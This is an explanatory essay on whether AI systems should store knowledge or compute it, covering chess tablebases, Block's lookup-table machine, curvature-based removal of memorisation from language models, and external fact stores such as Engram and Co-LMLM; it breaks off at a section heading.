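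Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and reward, objected to building knowledge into AI programs at all. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern he sees across 70 years of AI. Researchers build what they know about a field into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and eventually a more general method overtakes those programs by using far more computation. He attributes this to computing getting exponentially cheaper while researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount, which leads them to undervalue methods that improve with more of it.

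Sutton's cases include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computing beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, and later did far better with neural networks that learned what to look for. Sutton wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

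Sutton's examples relied on human knowledge more than he suggests. Deep Blue searched massively, but it also scored positions using thousands of features that people had designed, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) argued that vision networks relied on human ingenuity too. People had designed convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of an image, so that a network does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Sutton himself lists convolution among the few things still built into such networks.

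Search also needs a way to test each candidate. A computer can simulate millions of chess games because the rules are exact. Understanding AI's 2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that most important tasks are different, citing Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 materials for the filament of a light bulb. He could not have found the answer in a library or with a faster computer, so he had to run the experiments. Simulations can narrow the list of candidates, but they also have to start from measurements.

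Still, Sutton's lesson fits the history of Cyc well. It is about who should put the knowledge in, not how much knowledge the finished system needs. A language model trained the way he recommends stores far more than Cyc did.

Some researchers still argue for adding structured knowledge to AI, even after Cyc. In his obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, does not expect Cyc to replace language models, but says that the job of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". As a claim about what machines can do, this has become hard to defend, because models now answer most everyday questions without a hand-built store of knowledge. The better argument in 2026 is that explicit knowledge is easier to check. An engineer can read an explicit statement, correct it without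 disturbing the rest, and follow the steps from it to a conclusion, which is much harder with billions of weights. Developers who connect a model to a database of named things and the relations between them want the same benefits. Lenat and Feigenbaum also valued explicit rules because a program can apply other rules to them, and so check and debug its own knowledge.

### Stored answers and search in chess

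Chess offers a way to measure how far stored knowledge can replace reasoning. A program can work out a move during the game or look up an answer that somebody worked out earlier, and most programs do some of each. Understanding AI describes a student project that listed every four-move sequence, scored the final positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best first move. Even this simple search depended on stored knowledge, because it counted a queen as nine points and a rook as five. Players arrived at those values over a great many games; they aren't in the rules of chess.

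An endgame tablebase relies on storage alone. It covers every position with up to a certain number of pieces, and a program fills it by working backwards from checkmate. The program lists the positions and marks each checkmate as lost for the player who is mated. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this step until nothing changes, and any positions still unmarked are draws. A program that plays from the tablebase looks up the positions it could reach in one move and picks the best, so it plays without mistakes and without looking further ahead.

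*7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, describes one such set, which covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions with seven pieces in 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. The set took five months to generate. In one of those positions White can force a winning capture, but only after 517 moves by each side, which is further ahead than any search from the board could look.

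The difficulty is that the tables grow rapidly as pieces are added. The six-piece tables take about 150 gigabytes, and the seven-piece tables take more than 100 times as much. A partial set for eight pieces already takes 63 tebibytes, nearly four times as much as the seven-piece set. According to Lichess, this partial set covers only endings where a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way, which make up slightly more than half of the eight-piece endings that players reached on the site in 2025.

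A full game of chess starts with 32 pieces, and the computer scientist John Tromp has estimated that it has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, some 10^30 times as many as the seven-piece tables hold. If one gram could store the seven-piece set, a table for the whole game would weigh nearly as much as 200 Earths. Filling it at the pace of the seven-piece project would take about 5 × 10^29 years. A program for the full game therefore has to calculate, and stored knowledge can only shorten the calculation.

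Strong human players also rely on memory more than one might expect. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage largely disappeared, and all three placed only a few correctly.

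So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and remember each group as one item. Such patterns can also suggest good moves, which would explain how masters play well while examining far fewer positions than a computer does. The experiment had only three participants and tested recall, so the explanation of how masters choose moves is an inference. Later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. But the main result has held up, and it supports both sides of the argument. A master's stored patterns replace a good deal of search, as Lenat and Feigenbaum would expect, but they lose most of their value when a position is unlike any the master has seen.

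### A machine that answers from a table

The philosopher Ned Block considered an extreme case of storage in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He wanted to refute the view that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. He argues that intelligence also depends on what kind of internal processing produces the behaviour.

Block imagines a team that writes down every conversation up to a certain length in which one speaker always answers sensibly. They load the list into a machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its next line. When the person replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Up to that length, it would seem as intelligent as the people who wrote the list. But it only matches strings of letters, and Block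 thinks it plainly has no intelligence of its own.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, rejects the argument. The paper agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but holds that its use of language shows this, without any need to look inside. A machine that answers from a fixed list does have weaknesses in its use of language, since it can't describe what is on the table in front of it or what happened this morning. Its makers could add an entry for every possible camera image and every possible piece of news, but the list would then be far longer.

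The list of strings that Block's machine needs is impossibly long even for conversations of 1,000 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1,000, or about 10^1,431, possible strings of that length. The machine needs only the sensible ones, which are a tiny fraction of these. But English text carries about one bit of information per character, by the usual rough estimate, which still leaves about 2^1,000, or 10^301, sensible strings. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. On that estimate, the list would have more entries than that after about 270 characters, or roughly 50 words of conversation.

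None of this weakens Block's argument, because he only needs the machine to be conceivable. His argument shows that identical behaviour could come from very different processes, so behaviour alone does not prove how a machine arrived at an answer. But a real machine that can talk sensibly for several minutes about whatever a stranger brings up can't be looking up whole conversations, because the list would be too large to store. It must be computing its replies from something vastly smaller than that list. This rules out pure storage, but it doesn't show which computation the machine performs or how well it reasons. Storage alone could be enough to pass a fixed exam, since the answers to 1,000 known questions fit in a notebook.

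A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nearly 10^20 entries. A child who has learned the products of single digits and a rule for carrying can work out any of them without the table. This method takes some work each time, and it still relies on a small table of single-digit products. Any system that handles an open-ended range of problems must likewise store a limited amount and compute the rest.

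Another response to Block is that the machine's conversation does display intelligence, but the intelligence is that of whoever wrote the list. This seems right in this case, and it concedes his main point, because it explains the machine's lack of intelligence by how its answers came about. But the same reasoning would rule out too much if applied generally. Teachers supply much of what a student knows, and programmers supply every program, yet it would be odd to conclude that no student or program could ever solve a problem for itself.

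The chess tables show that a system's makers need not know the answers it stores. The people who wrote the generating program could not have played the 517-move win. A simple procedure found it by working backwards for months, and the table keeps only the results. Any reasoning took place while the program filled the table. It is better to ask whether a system can apply what it was given to a case that nobody worked out in advance than to ask who made it. A student who has learned to multiply can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, whereas Block's machine cannot reply once the conversation leaves its list.

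## Are facts and reasoning separate inside a trained language model?

A language model learns facts and methods in the same training, but the two could still end up in different parts of the network. Researchers can test this more directly than in a person by deleting part of a trained model and checking which abilities remain.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts consist mainly of weight matrices, large grids of numbers that turn one list of signals into another. A single weight usually helps with many unrelated tasks. Deleting weights one at a time therefore reveals little, so researchers look for patterns across a whole matrix or layer.

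### Sorting weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided weight matrices into parts according to how much the model's predictions depend on each part. They mainly used OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-weight model whose training text is public, so they could check which passages it had memorised.

Their method starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token. After training, changing the weights usually raises the loss, but some changes matter far more than others. A "direction" is a recipe for changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. Close to the trained weights, a step of size s in some direction raises the loss by roughly

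½ × curvature × s².

A step of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 4, and by about 0.001 if the curvature is 0.01. Directions with high curvature are called sharp, and those with low curvature are called flat.

Earlier research had linked memorisation to sharp directions, because reciting a passage word for word depends on certain weights having very particular values, and a small change ruins the recitation. Merullo and colleagues found that memorisation is instead linked to flat directions when they average the curvature over many texts, since a direction that only one text uses adds little to the average. Suppose one passage out of 10,000 depends on a direction with a curvature of 100, and the other passages don't use that direction at all. Its average curvature is only 0.01, while a direction that every passage uses with a curvature of 1 has an average of 1.

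Computing all the curvatures exactly would take too much memory. A 4,000 by 11,000 matrix has 44 million weights, and the exact calculation needs an entry for every pair of weights, or about 2 × 10^15 entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called K-FAC.

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At each matrix they recorded the incoming signals and the gradients, which measure how the loss would respond if each outgoing signal changed.
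2. They extracted the main patterns in the incoming signals and the main patterns in the gradients, with a strength for each pattern.
3. They paired every signal pattern with every gradient pattern. Each pair defines one component of the matrix, and the product of the two strengths estimates its curvature. Adding up all the components, in the right amounts, gives back the original matrix.
4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

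If the signal patterns had strengths of 10 and 1, and the gradient patterns 5 and 1, the four components would have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1. The largest alone would make up 76% of the total, so the edit would remove the other three.

Merullo and colleagues first checked that memorised text uses the flat components more than ordinary text does. At layer 22, the flattest half responded 23% more strongly to memorised text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. They then edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32 layers. They chose those layers using a set of memorised passages, but the edit itself doesn't require a list of what to remove.

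### What the edit removed

To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens from a memorised training passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 48. They also tested famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the layers. The table shows these results and some from their other tests, in per cent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |
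| Completing famous quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| TriviaQA, with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| OpenBookQA, with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| True-or-false (Boolean) expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Spotting formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 |
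| GSM8K, school word problems in arithmetic | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |

Recitation nearly disappeared, and recall of facts from memory (closed-book recall) fell to between 74% and 86% of its original level. The model did about as well as before on questions that came with the relevant text and on most logic problems. Before the edit, it did slightly better on TriviaQA from memory than with the article. After the edit, it scored seven points higher with the article. The model could still find and use a fact in the text when it could no longer recall that fact.

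The small gains in logic may be due to chance. The true-or-false test has 250 questions, so 4.8 points is a difference of 12 answers. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 19 to 23.

Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed after the edit, while accuracy on who runs a given company fell by 78%. The averaging explains this quite well. A fact that appears in many texts depends on directions that many texts use, so those directions look less flat and the edit leaves them in place. The edit therefore separates widely used material from rarely used material, and both groups include facts.

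The edit barely changed the model's scores on multiple-choice questions. Its score on OpenBookQA without the supplied fact fell only from 80.4% to 80.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, its psychology score rose by one point and its history score fell by less than two. If the edit had erased factual knowledge in general, these scores should have dropped much further. The edit seems to have damaged the model's ability to produce a fact unaided more than its ability to recognise one in a list.

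Other experiments have found the same gap. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that extra training in a specialist field cut a model's TriviaQA score from 65% to 44%, while its multiple-choice scores stayed level or rose slightly. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model twenty facts one after another. Facts the model could no longer recall when asked still kept a median 69% of their log-probability increase from training, and about two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. A failed recall test can therefore mean that the model has lost access to a fact it still stores. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased anything completely, and they expect further training could bring memorised text back.

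### Arithmetic falls with the facts

The edit damaged arithmetic, which most people would count as reasoning, at least as badly as factual recall. The model kept 66% of its original score on GSM8K and only 40% on multi-step arithmetic. On MMLU-Pro, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Most MMLU-Pro questions offer ten options, so guessing earns about 10%, and the edit removed more than half of the model's mathematics score above that level.

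On one GSM8K problem, the edited model set up the sum correctly but added it wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before the edit, the model worked out 80 and 160, added the three numbers and answered 260. After the edit, it wrote the same solution word for word, including "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220.

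Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums as if they were facts. Or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use, so it looks flat when averaged over ordinary text. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because their method only detects how widely the model uses a component.

The document-tracing study by Ruis and colleagues gives some evidence that models don't rely on memorised arithmetic, because the most influential documents rarely contained even the intermediate results of a problem. But "3 × 7 = 21" must occur in so many documents that no single one would stand out, so the method could miss a memorised result.

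Their broader findings fit the curvature results well. Each factual question depended mostly on its own set of documents, while mathematical questions of the same type depended on shared documents and relied less on any single one. Computer code was heavily over-represented among the most influential documents, whether they helped or hindered. A procedure that many documents teach and many questions need should produce sharp directions, while a fact that appears in only a few documents should produce flat ones.

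The two studies seem to disagree about arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues found that it behaves like a procedure, while Merullo and colleagues found that it behaves like a fact. This is probably because they measured different things. Ruis and colleagues traced the influences on whole worked solutions, which are mostly layout and explanation, while Merullo and colleagues used GSM8K scores, which depend only on the final number. A model could use the same method to set out thousands of problems and still do each calculation with narrow, specialised weights. If this is right, "reasoning" covers at least two abilities in these models, and the ability to calculate exactly is more like knowledge of facts.

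### The same split in other networks

Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on photographs after randomly mislabelling 10% of them. Because the wrong labels were random, the classifier could learn them only by memorising them. Before the edit, it gave the wrong label to 81.6% of the mislabelled photographs and the correct label to 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the wrong label to 3.5% and the correct label to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. So the classifier had learned enough to recognise most of the mislabelled objects, but the memorised labels had been overriding that knowledge.

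In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same idea on much smaller networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They made an image classifier memorise 500 pictures of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 or so directions of highest curvature in its first layer, it still recognised real photographs almost as well as before but gave fewer than 30% of the noise pictures their memorised labels. The same procedure did not separate recognition from memorisation in the last layer, where accuracy on both kinds of picture rose and fell together.

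They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. These networks first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at it as they memorised the rules in their training set. Removing flat directions from a feed-forward part recovered about half of the lost ability without retraining. Removing them from an attention part only did harm.

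This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one model or of the K-FAC approximation. But with mislabelled photographs, the separation was much cleaner when Bernstein and colleagues calculated the curvature from correctly labelled examples only, and researchers usually can't identify those in advance. Weak but useful features can also look flat and disappear along with the memorised ones. Bernstein and colleagues say such work supports the possibility of "intelligent yet ignorant" models, but they warn that larger networks may behave quite differently.

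### Do lower layers hold the knowledge?

If facts and reasoning occupied different layers, separating them would be much simpler. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that they do. They asked 15 models the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. In the "fast" condition the model had to give one letter with no explanation, and in the "slow" condition it reasoned at length first. They treat the fast score as a measure of knowledge and the difference between the two scores as the contribution of reasoning:

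slow − fast = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled.

The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 53.9% on the general exam MMLU when it answered fast and 50.0% when it reasoned first. Reasoning corrected 13.8% of all its answers but changed 17.7% from right to wrong. Most larger models gained a few points from reasoning. Averaged over the 15 models, reasoning raised scores by 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered them by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. A model that hasn't learned when a treaty was signed can't deduce the date, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to abandon a correct first answer.

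These figures are good evidence that knowledge and reasoning contribute differently to different subjects. They are less good as measurements of the two abilities. A model can do some calculation inside its layers before it writes a single letter, so the fast score includes some reasoning, and a long written solution often recalls facts along the way. There is also less room to improve when the fast score is already high. Yang and colleagues found that going from the smallest Qwen model to the 32-billion one raised the fast score by 25.6 points and the gain from reasoning by only 5.4. (Their abstract concludes from such results that size helps knowledge more, while their conclusion has it the other way round. The figures favour the abstract, with that reservation about room to improve.)

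Yang and colleagues base their claim about layers on two models, Qwen 7B and LLaMA 8B. They compared the signals in each layer between the fast and slow conditions, using a standard similarity measure. The signals were nearly the same in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. Yang and colleagues inferred that the models retrieve knowledge in the lower layers under both conditions, and that slow thinking then adds reasoning in the higher ones.

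This inference is weak. The two conditions used different instructions, and the model was about to write a single letter in one and a long explanation in the other. Higher layers are closest to the output, so they would probably differ between the conditions even if all layers contributed equally to the reasoning. Yang and colleagues also didn't disable any layers to see what the model could no longer do.

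Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, treated the idea of specialised layers as a hypothesis. They compared 16 models on 24 benchmarks, which they sorted by whether most questions need recall or steps such as inference and calculation. They then looked inside three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

One test measured the share of signals close to zero in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B as it processed questions from all 24 benchmarks. If the lower layers specialised in knowledge, they might respond differently to knowledge questions and reasoning questions. The test found no clear difference, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about one time in five (p = 0.19). Adding "Answer:" to the end of every question greatly changed how the benchmarks ranked on this measure, so the measure mostly reflected how the text ended.

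Another test used probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a layer's signals before the model has written anything. On two sets of factual science questions, the probes became more accurate through the middle and later layers. On logic and mathematics questions, they did little better than always guessing the most common option, except in Qwen, where the logic probe reached 46% against a baseline of 28%. This suggests that facts and reasoning differ in when the model processes them as much as in where. The model has often selected a factual answer before it starts to write, but it works out most answers to reasoning questions as it writes.

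These results do not confirm the layer claim. Lower layers might still store a fact and pass it up to a layer where a probe can read it, but the probes can't show that. Wang and colleagues did not disable any part of the models either, and say they found associations, not causes.

The edit to OLMo-2 changed only layers 23 to 25 of 32, and it damaged factual recall while leaving most logic intact. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' view that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. If they were right, the edit should have damaged logic and left most recall intact. The model may store facts in the lower layers and need the later ones to retrieve them, but then recall depends on both.

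The two studies agree much more about how models behave. Wang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step raised reasoning scores in 14 of the 16 but knowledge scores in only 9. They also found that knowledge scores rose more steadily than reasoning scores as models got larger. So there is good evidence that knowledge and reasoning respond differently to the same change, but little evidence that they occupy different layers.

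### When stored facts get in the way

A reasoning system fully separate from its facts should work equally well from true or false premises. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested this with questions such as which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to set aside one stored fact (Paris is in France) and still use another (the tower is in Paris).

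The main experiment used yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, so guessing would score 50%. When the premise agreed with what the models already knew, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking scored between 90% and 100%. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored 60% to 75%. When the premise contradicted what they knew, they did little better than guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its score on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions.

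The questions may explain part of this collapse. One example tells the model that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and asks whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. A sensible person might say no. The standard prompt also invited the models to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which could encourage them to use real-world facts. People have a similar weakness, since they tend to judge an argument as more valid when they already believe its conclusion. Both models are more than a year old, so the scores may be a poor guide to the best current ones.

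Yamin and colleagues ran a cleaner version with small transformers that they trained from scratch on facts about invented things. Once a network could combine two stored facts, they trained it further on false premises. It soon learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise, and it never learned to ignore irrelevant premises. With the same amount of stored knowledge, the network reached 100% accuracy on a comparison task without false premises. When they instead mixed false premises into the training from the beginning, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question.

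Interference shows that facts and reasoning are entangled in these models, but not that they have to be. A network can store a fact and still reason from its opposite when instructed to, if it has been trained enough to do so.

### What damage to a model can prove

Neurologists have long reasoned that if a brain injury destroys one ability and spares another, the two can't depend on exactly the same machinery. The same reasoning applies to the edit to OLMo-2, which impaired the model's ability to recite text but spared its ability to solve logic problems. Human ageing tends to do the opposite, sparing stored knowledge and wearing down fluid ability.

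However, damage that impairs one ability and spares another can also mean that the first is more fragile. In recitation, free recall and arithmetic, one wrong word or digit spoils the answer, whereas many logic questions offer a few options to choose from. Neurologists therefore look for a second injury with the opposite effect, which in a language model would be an edit that ruins reasoning and leaves factual recall intact.

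Merullo and colleagues' results hint that an edit can harm reasoning more than recall of facts. They compared their own edit with BalancedSubnet, an older method that learns from examples which weights to remove. BalancedSubnet lowered the model's score for spotting formal fallacies from 54.0% to 45.2%, but lowered its score on TriviaQA, answered from memory, only from 78.0% to 76.6%. However, the edited model often repeated the word "measure" over and over when given memorised text, and sometimes when given ordinary text, so broken output may account for the lower fallacy score.

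Average scores can also hide an edit's effects on particular tasks. The curvature edit lowered the average on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, only from 49.9% to 47.5%, but the changes on individual tasks ranged from a gain of 4.8 points to a loss of 22.8. How well reasoning appears to survive the edit depends on how many of the tasks involve counting.

Even a single test may not measure what its name suggests. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option in a science test and a mathematics test with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell by a median of 35 points, but by only about one point when they added the phrase as an extra wrong option. The models had evidently relied on seeing the right answer in the list, even in mathematics, where they could in principle have worked it out first.

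The weights have no natural boundary between facts and reasoning either. Merullo and colleagues chose a cutoff that kept 60% of the curvature, but the scale is continuous, and every task they examined used components from both ends of it. The evidence supports partial separation, in which exact recall depends more on narrowly used components and logic more on widely shared ones. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models, and the separation might be different in larger ones.

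Editing a finished model also can't show how it learned to reason. The logic that survived in OLMo-2 developed during training on all the facts that the edit later disrupted, so the model may have needed those facts to learn to reason, even if it no longer needs them. To find out, researchers have to keep the facts out of the weights during training.

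## Can a model be built to reason while its facts are kept elsewhere?

Several groups have changed what goes into a model's weights during training. They have given models a separate store for facts, taught them procedures before any facts, or removed a whole subject from the training text.

### A lookup table inside the network

A standard language model has no quick way to look something up, so it has to reconstruct even a fixed phrase layer by layer. One analysis followed a model as it read "Diana, Princess of Wales". After two layers, its signals for the last word represented only a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 they represented a royal title, and at layer 6 they identified Diana. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, regard this as wasted effort. They designed a table called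 Engram that supplies such phrases directly.

In their main model, two of the 30 layers have an Engram table. At those layers, the network does the following for each token.

1. It merges trivial variants such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, and turns each sequence into row numbers with a hash function, a fixed rule of arithmetic that always gives the same number for the same input. About 10^15 three-token sequences are possible, far too many for a row each, so some have to share. The network therefore uses eight hash functions for each length, because two phrases that share a row under one function seldom share a row under the others.
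3. It fetches the 16 rows and joins them into one list of numbers. This takes the same time however large the table is.
4. It compares this list with the layer's current signals, which already reflect the earlier text, and calculates a "gate" between 0 and 1.
5. It multiplies the retrieved values by the gate and adds them to the current signals. The ordinary layers then carry on as usual.

The gate is

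α = σ(h · k / √d),

where h is the layer's current signals, k is a version of the retrieved list, d is the number of signals, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A strong match of 3 gives a gate of 0.95, and a mismatch of −3 gives 0.05. The gate is necessary because a phrase can have more than one meaning. "Michael Jordan" might be the basketball player or the computer scientist, and a gate near zero lets the network ignore an entry that doesn't fit the rest of the text.

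### Storage helped reasoning more than recall

DeepSeek's models already use mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The rest are unused for that token, so they add capacity with almost no extra computation. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether some of that unused capacity would be more useful as a lookup table.

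They trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens, and both used 3.8 billion parameters per token. One model chose from 72 experts in each layer. The other chose from 55, and the 5.7 billion parameters this freed went into Engram. A third model also chose from 55 experts but had an Engram table more than three times as large. The table below shows some of the models' scores, in per cent.

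| Test | Experts only | With Engram | With larger Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

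The paper's abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but the listed scores differ by 3.0. Scores improved on every reported benchmark when Engram replaced some of the experts, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Oddly, this store of phrases raised reasoning scores more than trivia scores.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by saying that the table effectively makes the model deeper. When the table supplies the meaning of a familiar phrase, the early layers don't have to work it out and can start on the rest of the problem. The signals at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without the table. Attention also seems to have had more capacity left for distant text. On a test of finding several items hidden in a long document, the score rose from 84.2% to 97.0%. The gain was just as large when the researchers stopped training the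 Engram model early, so that it predicted text no better than the model without the table.

Similar signals are weak evidence by themselves, as Yang and colleagues' claim about layers showed. The case is much stronger here because the signals accompany a controlled change to the design and a gain in the abilities that the explanation predicts.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the finished model. Its scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while reading comprehension kept 81% to 93%. The model was never trained to work without its table, so some of the drop may come from the sudden change. But the contrast is large, and it helps explain the small gain on trivia. In a model trained without a table, the experts store many of the same facts, so adding Engram mostly moved those facts to a place where retrieving them takes less computation.

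Moving more parameters into the table helps only up to a point. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues varied the table's share of the spare parameters while keeping the total fixed. Prediction error followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when the table had 20% to 25% of the spare parameters. Beyond that, the error rose again, and at about 60% the model was no better than one with no table. They conclude that "memory cannot replace computation" once too few experts remain. The third model's results also suggest a limit. Tripling its table brought almost no gain on MMLU and MATH and lowered its score on HumanEval, though Cheng and colleagues think longer training would have helped.

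Engram separates out what can be looked up with a three-token key, which is slightly different from separating facts from reasoning. Its gate opens for stock phrases such as "by the way" as well as names such as "Alexander the Great". A fact that depends on a whole paragraph has no such key, so the rest of the network still has to store it or work it out.

The design also lets a computer fetch the rows before the network needs them, because the row numbers depend only on the text. Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on an AI chip, and doing so slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%.

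### A model that queries instead of memorising

Engram's entries are lists of numbers, so nobody can read them or correct a single fact in them. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, built a model with a store that people can read. It is a limited-memory language model, meaning it learns to query a store for facts that an ordinary model would memorise.

In their method, a large commercial model first marks the facts in a small sample of the training text and writes a question that each fact answers. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the fact might be "Warsaw" and the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" Two smaller models learn from this sample and mark up the rest of the text.

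The new model then learns to predict the text in the usual way, except that the loss excludes the words inside a marked fact, so training does not reward it for memorising "Warsaw". The loss still includes the marker that opens the fact, so the model learns when to consult the store. A second training goal makes the model's internal signals at that marker similar to those for the matching question and different from those for other questions.

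When the finished model writes an opening marker, the software uses the signals at that point as a query. It finds the closest entry in the store and pastes the entry's text into the answer, and the model continues from there. Each entry is ordinary text with a link to its source document. The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, and a larger one that adds general web pages has 2.2 billion.

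Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters. The table compares the larger model's scores after training on general web text with those of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without its store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
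| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (accuracy of short biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Co-LMLM's SimpleQA score is about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, both far larger models. But those models answered from memory while Co-LMLM could use its store, so the comparison shows how much access to stored facts helps and is little evidence of how the models themselves compare.

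The last column is better evidence of separation. Without the store, the model's factual scores fell sharply, to below the ordinary model's on four of the five tests. But its weights still hold some facts. It could still complete a third of the T-REx statements, and its biographies were slightly more accurate than the ordinary model's. Some facts probably entered the weights through text that the annotation had missed, and others are easy to guess from context.

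A fact can now be removed by deleting its entries. Feldman and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark that measures how well a model can forget invented facts. After the deletion, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those facts from the answers of a model that had never seen them, and its other abilities did not suffer. A method that changes the weights to forget the same facts made the model worse at other things. Deleting entries has a large practical advantage over editing weights, which may still contain a fact that the model can no longer recite.

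Co-LMLM's general language understanding stayed close to the ordinary model's, so moving facts out of the weights did little harm. But it did not bring the gain in reasoning that Engram did. The models may be too small for such a gain to appear. Feldman and colleagues describe their experiments as modest in scale and mostly about the sort of facts found in Wikipedia.

### Teaching procedures before facts

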